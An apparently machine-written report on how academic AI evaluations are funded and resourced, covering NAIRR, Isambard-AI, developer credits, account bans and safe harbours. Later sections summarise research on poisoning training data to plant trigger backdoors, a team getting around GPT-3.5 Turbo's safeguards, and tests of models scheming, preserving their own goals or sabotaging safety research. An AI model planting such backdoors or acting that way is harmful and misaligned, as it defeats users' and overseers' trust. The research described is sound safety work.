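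Even the first inference has exceptions, because models have different strengths. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But K3.1 Pro ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which scores models on how real users' agent sessions turn out, though it was still the best open-weight model there (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

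Safety results from open models carry over to closed models less well than capability results do. Companies train their models to behave differently, and closed models also have filters that open ones lack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by a few months in hacking and biology capability, but it refused none of the dangerous tasks. Using its refusal rate to estimate Claude's would give a badly wrong answer.

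Methods carry over from open-weight to closed models better than results do. A team can develop a test on an open-weight model with free GPU time, fix the broken tasks, work out how many repeats the test needs, and then pay for a single careful run on a closed model. This could save a lot of money, because most of the tokens in a new evaluation are used in runs that never appear in the paper.

Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake, because anyone can download them and developers can't withdraw them afterward. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

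## Can academics test closed models without developer credits?

Academics can test closed models without developer credits if they can pay for access. Public machines can't run these models, so every test goes through the developer or a licensed cloud company, and both accept paying customers. For example, a researcher can open an account and use Claude through Anthropic's API without contacting the company first.

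Academics can afford small studies without developer credits. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) checked AI weather advice against alerts from the US National Weather Service, and its author personally paid about $7 for the model calls. Agent evaluations are harder to fund because a single run can cost thousands of dollars, and public programmes offer little money that university teams can spend on tokens.

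A developer could also install a closed model on a public machine. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three US national laboratories. Neither NAIRR nor AIRR offers university researchers anything similar.

### The model credits inside NAIRR

NSF expected researchers to use NAIRR for this kind of work. At the launch in 2024, NSF's computing director, Katie Antypas, gave the example of someone who needs access to large models to study validation and verification, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. According to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, open models are available through the NAIRR portal, but researchers have to apply for API access to some others.

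NSF lists these offers of closed models from the pilot phase:

| Company | Offer | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude's API for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
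| Microsoft | OpenAI's models through Azure, alongside $20 million in Azure credits | Research in general |

Only OpenAI's first offer explicitly includes evaluations. A million dollars would pay for 25 studies the size of HAL's $40,000 comparison of agents, or about 540 runs of the TerminalBench example. In August 2024, *Broadening Access to AI resources through the National AI Research Resource* (Geva, 2024) put non-government contributions at about $80 million, so OpenAI's two offers made up less than 2% of the total.

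Anthropic's offer is much narrower. A team could use it to test how well Claude answers questions about climate science, but not to study whether Claude deceives its users.

It isn't clear how much of this researchers have used. Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that 80% of partner resources were in use after the first year and that industry had supported 172 projects. Those figures cover everything companies donated, including GPUs and software as well as model access. NAIRR publishes each project's abstract and allocated resources, so an outsider could count the awards of OpenAI credits but might not be able to determine their value.

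At least some of the access went to research other than evaluation. Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that a University of Michigan team used OpenAI's models and two donated clouds to design materials for energy storage. NAIRR's training slides, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), include an example request for OpenAI tokens that also isn't for evaluation. The team wanted GPT-4o to answer queries on a public data website and asked for $16,000 over 12 months, based on 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. The slides label this request "excellent", although they give the monthly cost as $1,335 when it should be $1,375.

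Still, the example shows evaluators how to request tokens. A team would estimate its token use from a trial run, multiply by the current price and ask for the total in dollars. An award of $16,000 would cover eight runs of the TerminalBench example on GPT-6.2 Astra.

UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a February 2026 guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, still lists API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that the new operations center will continue the partnership with companies. But the original offers were for a pilot due to expire in January 2026, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's copy of the 2024 call warned that NAIRR might remove resources once projects had claimed them. An applicant should ask how much OpenAI credit is left before designing a study around it.

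NAIRR's reviewers judge each proposal before it goes to the matching committee, which includes the providers, so OpenAI doesn't choose the recipients alone. This is better than applying to OpenAI directly, because the first judgment is about scientific merit. But Antypas describes the companies' contributions as voluntary, so NSF probably couldn't make OpenAI supply tokens to a project the company objected to.

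### The developers' own programmes

Researchers can also apply to the companies directly. The amounts and rules vary, and some published terms are more than a year old.

| Programme | What it gives | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Public models only; quarterly review |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free API credits for safety and alignment research | Public models only |
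| Anthropic AI for Science | Free API credits, mainly for biology and life sciences | Biosecurity review; some countries excluded |

The OpenAI terms come from Granted AI's grant directory, *1,000+ Opportunities*. OpenAI gives priority to early-stage researchers, especially those with little money, and the programme's topics include alignment, robustness and fairness. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $1,000 would pay for more than 80 runs of the $12 question list, which would help a student test an idea. It would cover only about half of one TerminalBench run, so it is far too little for comparing agents.

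Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is the closest match to independent safety testing. As of May 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't give participants access to unreleased or experimental models because the programme had so many users. Participants can therefore start testing a model only after its release, too late for their results to affect the decision to release it.

AI for Science offers larger awards. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported a maximum of $20,000 a month when the programme launched. An evaluation of Claude's ability to plan biology experiments might qualify, but the programme is for people who want to use AI in research. A project that looks for Claude's failures may not appeal to the selectors. Recipients have to take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic can analyse and use in anonymised publications.

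Anthropic has a separate discount on Claude subscriptions for scientists. This doesn't help with automated testing because Anthropic excludes the API from the offer.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and develops its own, has supported academics through its Accelerate Foundation Models Research programme. The projects Microsoft lists include one at Stanford that aimed partly to improve benchmarks for language understanding.

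Some evaluations combine company help with public money. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a large academic study of how to explain and predict AI performance, thanks OpenAI for research access to several models and lists support from Microsoft's programme, the Spanish government and the EU. The team either still needed OpenAI's help despite the public grants or chose to use both.

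### Cloud credits that might buy tokens

The most promising public route in the US is CloudBank, an NSF-funded service that sets up commercial cloud accounts for researchers, tracks the spending and sends alerts. NAIRR applicants can request it, and the awards are in dollars instead of GPU-hours. ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail* says researchers can spend the awards on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

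Anthropic sells Claude on three of those four clouds, and Azure sells OpenAI's models. A researcher could therefore use a CloudBank award to buy tokens without asking either developer for credits. But ACCESS classifies CloudBank as a computing resource and doesn't mention models, so an applicant would need written confirmation that the award covers them.

Microsoft's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) tells researchers to request Azure through CloudBank and says they can use the Azure OpenAI Service. They can also use the other models in Azure's catalogue, except those that require Azure Marketplace, the store for other companies' products. That exception may well rule out Claude.

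NAIRR's January 2026 list showed Amazon's and Google's cloud donations as paused, but ACCESS's entry, updated in August, includes both companies. The donations may have resumed, or public money may be paying for that part of the service.

Microsoft's choices suggest that donated credits tend to go to applied science. Its page names seven finalists for a set of larger Azure awards. Their projects include low-carbon cement, carbon capture, drugs for motor neurone disease and chip design. A team studying Alzheimer's disease also planned to create an open benchmark for "AI scientist" systems. The competition was for scientific grand challenges, so it was of little use to someone who wanted to test GPT-6.2 Astra for dangerous behaviour.

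Researchers can also include cloud spending in a proposal to NSF's computer science directorate or add it to an existing NSF award, according to the University of Central Florida's *NSF CloudBank*. CloudBank pays the cloud company, so the researcher doesn't have to handle invoices. This is more independent than asking for donated Azure credits because no donor helps choose the project.

However, academics who buy access through a cloud provider may still depend on a company with a financial interest in the model. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), published by Vanderbilt University, puts the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two thirds and notes that their parent companies can supply, compete with and invest in the same customer. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A team that buys Claude from Amazon avoids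 Anthropic's selection process but still relies on a company that profits from Claude's success.

### Who can say no

The table compares the ways to pay. With any of them, the model's developer can also suspend an account for breaking its rules or ask the cloud company to do so.

| Source of money | Who chooses the project | Who can end the support | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits from the developer | The developer | The developer | Approved topics, an expiry date, sometimes interviews |
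| Developer credits through NAIRR | Public reviewers and a committee that includes the providers | The developer or NAIRR | The donor's topics; open results |
| Donated cloud credits | The same reviewers and committee, for NAIRR | The cloud company or NAIRR | Only some models covered |
| Cloud credits bought with public money | A public funder | The public funder | Only approved services |
| Grant money | The funder | The funder | Budget rules; tokens must count as a research cost |

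Grant money is best for independence, but governments can withdraw support too, as the NSF did with many grants in 2025. A university's own money is less likely to be withdrawn. For a study costing a few hundred dollars, a small departmental fund may be better than any of the programmes above.

British academics have fewer choices, since AIRR doesn't yet offer them model or cloud credits. A university team that wants to test Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra must find a grant, use university money or ask the developer for credits.

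### Why GPU-hours don't pay the token bill

At $2.50 an hour, 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI are worth about $25,000. That much cash would pay for 13 runs of the TerminalBench example on GPT-6.2 Astra, but the computing time can't be used to buy tokens.

Public computing can still cover the parts of an evaluation that happen outside the model. How much this saves depends on the test:

| Evaluation | Total cost | Part that public computing could cover | Left to pay |
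|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench example, GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,840 | $155 (8%) | $1,685 |
| MLE-bench, o1-preview | About $5,500 | $2,700 (49%) | About $2,800 |
| MLE-bench, same tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra prices | $4,320 | $2,700 (63%) | $1,620 |
| PaperBench, o1 | $9,680 | $360 (4%) | $9,320 |

Public GPUs would help most with MLE-bench. A British team with a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours could complete five runs, using 9,000 GPU-hours that would otherwise cost $13,500 to rent. The team would still pay about $14,000 for tokens at o1-preview's old prices, or $8,100 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices if the newer model used the same number of tokens.

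If GPT-6.2 Astra used three times as many tokens as assumed, the tokens for one run would cost $4,860, and free GPUs would cover only 36% of the total. So a programme that gives out only GPU-hours becomes less useful for testing closed models as agents learn to make use of longer runs.

A team could shift a little more of the cost onto public GPUs by replacing a closed grader with an open-weight one. In PaperBench, this would save up to $1,320 in API fees and raise the public share from 4% to 17%. The agent's tokens would still cost $8,000.

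A researcher who has a large GPU award but no grant to pay for a closed model's tokens will probably ask the developer for credits. Public computing can therefore make a study possible and still leave it dependent on the company whose model it tests.

### Do credits make a study less independent?

The main worry about developer credits is that a company can influence research without asking for anything improper. It can give credits to researchers whose topics it is comfortable with and turn down the rest. A researcher who hopes for more credits next year might soften a harsh conclusion. The company also learns from the application what the researcher plans to test, perhaps months before the study begins.

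Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made a version of this argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They concluded that company access programmes couldn't replace independent access because the programmes reached too few kinds of researchers, had too little funding and were subject to corporate incentives. OpenAI's $1,000 limit supports the point about funding.

There is also a good case for credits, because a student with no grant can use them to run a test that otherwise wouldn't happen. Hugging Face warns that if only the leading labs can afford reliable results on expensive benchmarks, outside checks will be partial or absent unless someone subsidises them. Refusing the developers' money would worsen the shortage of outside checks unless public funders replaced it.

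Paying customers also face many of the same restrictions:

| Restriction | With developer credits | As a paying customer |
|---|---|---|
| The company selects who can test | Yes | No, apart from ordinary account checks |
| The company sees the research plan first | Usually | Usually not |
| The topic has to suit the programme | Often | No |
| Usage rules and bans apply | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards block some requests | Yes | Yes |
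| The company can change or retire the model | Yes | Yes |

Public money would solve the first three problems but not the other three. The first three are probably the ones that matter for tests of mathematics or coding. They matter less for tests of hacking or biology, because researchers need the developer's approval to get past the safeguards no matter who pays for the tokens.

Publication rules vary by award. NAIRR requires open results, which should help researchers resist pressure to withhold unfavorable ones. Researchers who take credits directly from a company don't have that protection, so they should get written agreement that they can publish without the company's approval.

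### Is there evidence that credits change findings?

Nobody seems to have compared AI evaluations by who paid for the tokens. The closest good evidence comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results than studies with other funding, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

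AI credits are a weaker form of sponsorship than drug company funding. A drug company often designs the trial and may control the data, while a researcher with $1,000 of API credits designs the test and keeps the outputs. Credits therefore seem unlikely to influence research as much, but they probably have some effect, especially on which studies get done.

HAL's team used some OpenAI credits and still published results that made OpenAI's models look bad, which is mildly reassuring. On GAIA, one agent using OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5% of the questions right, while a different agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. But HAL also had grants, and its leaders were already well known. A junior researcher who depended entirely on one company's credits would have more to lose.

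Published papers provide little evidence about how AI companies choose which research to support with credits. If OpenAI rejects a proposal to test whether ChatGPT encourages delusions, there may never be a paper to compare with the ones OpenAI supported. To learn how companies choose, researchers would need them to publish a list of the applications they received, or at least the number they rejected in each research area.

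Researchers who pay for their own tokens can still have a conflict of interest. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* cost $7 in tokens. Its author paid the full amount but had also built the system under test, which was in a competition with prize money. The paper discloses this and includes the test cases, code, prompts and raw model responses, so anyone who doubts the result can check it for a few dollars. A $40,000 comparison of agents is much harder to check by rerunning it, so publishing the full logs is more important.

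### Bans and sudden loss of access

Testing a model's safety often means asking it for things its usage rules forbid. An automated system may not be able to tell a researcher from someone with bad intentions, and a suspended account can end a study halfway through.

In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen, a paying customer of the image generator Midjourney, tested whether it would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. It often did, and Midjourney banned him. He then opened new accounts to continue the work, as he and Gary Marcus described in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). A university researcher might not be able to do the same, because opening a second account to avoid a ban can break the company's terms and perhaps the university's rules.

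Companies also retire models for commercial reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, then its coding model. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), counted about a hundred academic papers that had used it. After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex through its access programme. People in the programme were therefore better off than paying customers, but other scientists could repeat the experiments only with OpenAI's approval.

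A model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The drop was partly because the June version followed instructions to reason step by step less readily, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics in general. But a team that ran half of its tests in March and half in June could have mistaken the effect of the update for a difference between its two experiments.

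Developers now commonly offer dated versions of their models, which solves this problem until they retire the version. A team can't protect itself against losing access altogether. The director of Bristol's supercomputing centre cited this risk as a reason for public computing, but a public machine protects only research on open-weight models.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue people who test its model in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that anyone who lost an account should be able to appeal.

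The second promise matters more in everyday research, because lawsuits against academic testers are rare, whereas bans can be automatic. It is also harder to keep, because criminals would claim to be researchers if that got them past the company's monitoring. Having universities vet researchers would help, but it would do little for independent testers.

OpenAI already had a policy that protected people looking for ordinary security flaws. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended it to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their proposal. The promise not to sue these researchers is a real concession, but it doesn't stop automated systems from banning their accounts.

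The largest step since then is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agreed not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow rules, such as not disrupting the service or looking at users' data.

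The Code therefore combines free access with much of the protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Its main weakness is that each company still decides whom to admit, because the Code requires companies to publish criteria for applicants but doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate". For academics, this access could improve on developer credits by adding a right to publish and reducing the fear of losing their accounts, but it would not replace public money.

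### Access deeper than an API

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that an API isn't enough to find some serious problems. They want auditors to be able to study closed models as they could with open weights, for example by examining activations or fine-tuning the model, and to search for attacks more efficiently. They also ask developers to share information about how they trained and tested the model.

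Companies have good reasons not to hand over model weights, which are valuable and dangerous if stolen. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests a compromise in which developers would offer research APIs. Researchers could use these to examine a model's internals or fine-tune it while the weights stayed on the company's computers. NDIF already provides similar access to open-weight models, so the approach is technically feasible. Preventing users from extracting enough information to copy the model is harder.

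Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic's verification programmes and OpenAI's Trusted Access relax some cyber safeguards for approved users. The EU Code goes further on paper by covering access to the model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. None of these arrangements lets ordinary academics inspect the activations of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

More public money alone wouldn't change that, because developers don't sell this kind of access. A government could negotiate it for researchers. If the CREATE AI Act became law, its provision for structured access would give NAIRR a mandate to ask for more than credits, but developers would still have to agree.

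## Which evaluations have run on public compute, and who paid for the rest?

The safety studies most clearly linked to Isambard-AI involved training small language models rather than testing leading ones. Researchers who tested closed models have relied on grants, developer credits and sometimes their own money.

A year after Isambard-AI's launch, the University of Bristol highlighted two AISI projects that had used it. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to test how easily someone could corrupt a model's training data. The other studied how depictions of AI in training data affect a model's later behaviour. The university doesn't name either paper. The first is identifiable from its partners and result, but the second was matched only by its description, so that match is less certain.

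### How few documents can poison a model

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post documents that teach a model a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

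In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens.

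A successful attack would make the trained model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To check this, the team gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the continuations were.

The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents.

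In two more sets of experiments, the team again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In one, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present.

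These results don't show that 250 web pages could plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant also removed the backdoors from early training, at least in the small models the team checked.

It is unclear how much of this work ran on Isambard-AI. Souly, Rando and colleagues thank its staff for computing resources but do not say which experiments used them. They ran the Pythia experiments on Baskerville, another publicly funded supercomputer, at the University of Birmingham. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the main experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, so its 72 models may have run on Anthropic's computers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's computers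 through the public API.

### How stories about AI affect a model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for the second project. If this is the right paper, calling it an AISI project is generous, because only one of its six authors works at AISI. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group in Cambridge, led the study.

The team tested whether training a model on many accounts of AI deceiving people or seeking power makes it more likely to act that way. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. For the second version, the team filtered out most of the text about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts either badly or well.

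The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had none, so they tested whether the effect would spread to new situations.

| Training data | Bad action chosen, article scenarios | Bad action chosen, textbook scenarios |
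|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones hurt. Guessing would give 50%, so the models with scores of 45% and 51% may have had no clear preference on those scenarios. The extra bad examples also had no effect on the textbook scenarios. A score of 6% on scenarios with no matching documents is hard to explain by guessing or memorisation.

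The benefit also lasted through assistant training. After both models had the same training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The added examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The main weakness is that the test only involves choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task with tools. Models this small can't do such tasks. The team also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points.

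### How far the models were from frontier scale

Tice and colleagues describe their models as "well behind the frontier" and often comparable to Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as their models and 215 times as many as the largest model in the poisoning study. Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token, and counting only those lowers the ratios to 15 and 8.

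The poisoning result may well hold for larger models, since it held across a 20-fold range of sizes. But Kimi, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than 200 times the size of the largest model tested, which had 13 billion.

These studies used small models partly because they had to train several. Tice and colleagues estimate that each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Their baseline started from an existing model, so the three versions they trained from scratch would have taken about 60,000 GPU-hours, or the equivalent of six Gateway awards. Renting that time at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost $150,000.

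The poisoning study's team doesn't report how much computing it used, so the figure here is an estimate. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The 72 models would therefore have needed about 220,000 GPU-hours, worth $550,000, at the efficiency Tice and colleagues achieved.

The same arithmetic shows why nobody does this at frontier scale on a public machine. Each of AIRR's largest awards, of 1.4 million GPU-hours, could train one model with about 115 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, leaving no GPU-hours to train a second model for comparison.

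Free GPU time was therefore far more useful to these teams than it would be to most people testing a closed model. The studies also needed full control of the training data, so even unlimited access to Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't have replaced the GPU time.

### Closed models as research assistants

Both studies still used closed models to prepare or grade material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios for Tice and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote some of the synthetic documents, alongside four open models. In the poisoning study, an older Claude model wrote more harmful questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied harmful answers after the team got around its safeguards. GPT-4o then judged whether models had complied.

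Generating synthetic documents can become expensive. Tice and colleagues' documents came to about 11 billion tokens, which would cost about $110,000 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's output price of $10 per million. They don't report how many tokens each model generated, but using smaller open models is an obvious way to shift some of the cost onto GPUs.

Researchers can also pay with credits from AI developers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), another Geodesic Research study, used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to write synthetic data and judge the results. It used Isambard-AI for computing. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports Geodesic Research.

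The credits raise less concern here than they would in a test of OpenAI's or Anthropic's own models. The credits paid for tools, so the companies had little commercial interest in the result, though a judge model can still bias a study.

Geodesic got its time on Isambard-AI for that study through AISI, which isn't one of UKRI's application routes. AISI has priority access to AIRR and can evidently share some of it with outside groups. While the larger UKRI routes are closed, working with AISI may be the most realistic way for a British safety researcher to get more than a Gateway award. But this gives AISI a say in which outside safety research gets done.

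### Evaluation projects in NAIRR

NAIRR's first round supported 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. By March 2026, the total had passed 670, according to a copy of the programme's home page in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The table lists five projects on safety, robustness or evaluation.

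| Project | Resource | Models |
|---|---|---|
| University of Utah, trustworthiness of compressed models | 20,000 hours on Delta | Compressed language models |
| Florida State University, patient–clinician communication | 2,000 H100 hours on Anvil AI | Open-source language models |
| University of Louisiana at Lafayette, security of code models | Not given | Language models trained to write code |
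| University of Washington, backdoor attacks | Not given | "Large models" |
| University of Illinois, reliability of AI agents | Partnership with IBM and the AI Alliance | Agents built on language models |

The Utah project is the clearest case of an evaluation. The University of Utah describes a plan, led by computer scientist Vivek Srikumar, to compare several methods of compressing models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and might let it fit on a laptop or phone, but it could also make the model less accurate or less safe. NCSA (2024) reports that doctoral students were testing the models' accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness. NCSA says the work used DeltaAI rather than Delta, so the team may have used both machines.

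The answer would help anyone who tests large open-weight models, because testers often run compressed versions to save memory. If compression changes how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a safety score for the compressed version won't apply to the original.

Florida State University's *School Researchers Secure National AI Infrastructure Award to Advance Patient–Clinician Communication* describes an allocation for fine-tuning open-source models and then evaluating them. The award is fairly small. On Isambard-AI, 2,000 GPU-hours would run Kimi for about four days.

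NAIRR featured the Louisiana and Washington projects on its home page. The Washington project concerns the same kind of attack as the AISI poisoning study. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists the Illinois project, which aims to make agents more reliable. That project is a collaboration with a company and its partners on open-source software, so it isn't a good example of independent testing on a public machine.

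None of these announcements gives results or names the exact models, which is normal for news about an award but leaves little evidence of what researchers achieved with the computing. The clearest published case is KnotGym, the rope-tying test that a Cornell team developed with a start-up allocation.

Other projects have used similar language for different work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* lists "trustworthy AI for science" among the uses of the laboratory's specialised AI hardware. Microsoft lists a project on trustworthy and secure agents for chip design, which mainly aims to build a better design tool. Counting every project with "trustworthy" in its description would greatly overstate how much evaluation NAIRR supports.

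NAIRR can make larger awards than those in the table. NYU Tandon received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta for research on AI vision models. An evaluation team with a strong proposal might get a similar amount, but that would cover only two or three training runs like those in the study by Tice and colleagues, and they would run on older chips.

### Who paid for tests of closed models

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge funding for HAL from two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Schmidt Sciences, and from two research initiatives at Princeton University. OpenAI also gave the team API credits to test OpenAI's models. Kapoor and colleagues don't say how much of the $40,000 the credits covered, but the grants presumably paid for the tokens for Anthropic's and Google's models.

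Kapoor and colleagues ran their agents on virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud and don't list any public computing programme among their supporters. Public compute could have run two of the nine models, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, because they were open-weight. This would also have kept the weights fixed, whereas the team found that some hosting companies replace them without telling users.

The table adds two studies from the previous section, *General Scales* and the test of severe-weather advice, as well as the parts of AISI's work that involved closed models.

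| Study | Closed models tested | Access | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | APIs | Philanthropy, Princeton and OpenAI credits |
| *General Scales* | Several from OpenAI | Research access from OpenAI | OpenAI, Microsoft, the Spanish government and the EU all gave support |
| Severe-weather advice | A system built by the author | Paid model calls | The author, about $7 |
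| Poisoning study | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's fine-tuning API | Not stated |
| AISI alignment case study | Three Claude models and GPT-5 | Included one Claude model before release | Not stated |

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Some secondary reports link the study to Isambard-AI, but the paper doesn't mention the machine. It also gives no figure for computing or token costs.

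Apart from running the closed models, the test needed little hardware. The team used Petri, an open-source tool in which a second AI model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. That second model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also closed. The test didn't run a real company network or real training jobs on GPUs, so there would have been almost nothing to run on a public supercomputer.

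Access to the models affected the study much more than computing did. The team could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned in its visible output that it might be in a test, but it may have done so in its hidden reasoning. In one comparison, the team had to use the released version of Claude Opus 4.5 because the early version had availability problems. Even a government evaluator with priority on public machines depends on the access each developer provides.

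In these cases, public machines have been useful for controlled experiments on small or open models. None of the reports on tests of closed models mentions using public computing time to run the model or pay for its tokens. Some of that testing still had public funding, since Spain and the EU supported *General Scales* and the British government funds AISI.

The sample is too small to show how common either arrangement is. The University of Bristol chose projects that reflected well on its machine, and NAIRR's announcements cover a tiny fraction of its awards. Funding statements are also incomplete. A professor who spends $300 of department money on tokens may not mention it, and a team that prepares a test on a public machine may not say which parts ran there.

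No study here reports running a frontier-scale open-weight model on a public machine, although a Gateway award could keep Kimi running for three weeks. Some of the hundreds of other projects may have run one.

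## Is public compute large enough and quick enough for evaluation?

Isambard-AI is large enough for a lot of evaluation work, although it is tiny compared with the computers that AI companies use. Getting time on it soon after a new model comes out is harder. UKRI has had no open route to a large university award since July 2026, and a standard NAIRR application can take longer than the gap between two frontier model releases.

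### How much computing there is

Isambard-AI could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if all 5,448 chips ran constantly. Its operators leave a little of that free to prevent long queues, and Olson reports 90% use. Three quarters of its time goes to academic research, which at that level of use comes to roughly 32 million GPU-hours a year.

UKRI has already promised a good part of that, including up to 8 million in the *AI open access call*. Another 6 million are for the Turing AI Pioneer fellows, who hold three-year research grants. UKRI puts each fellow's share at 500,000. The table shows these amounts as a share of Isambard-AI, although the fellows may do some of their work on Zenith.

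| | GPU-hours a year | Share of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| All chips running constantly | 47.7 million | 100% |
| Academic research, at 90% use | About 32 million | 68% |
| 2026 Open Access call | 8 million | 17% |
| Turing AI Pioneer fellows | 2 million | 4% |
| One Gateway award | 10,000 | 0.02% |

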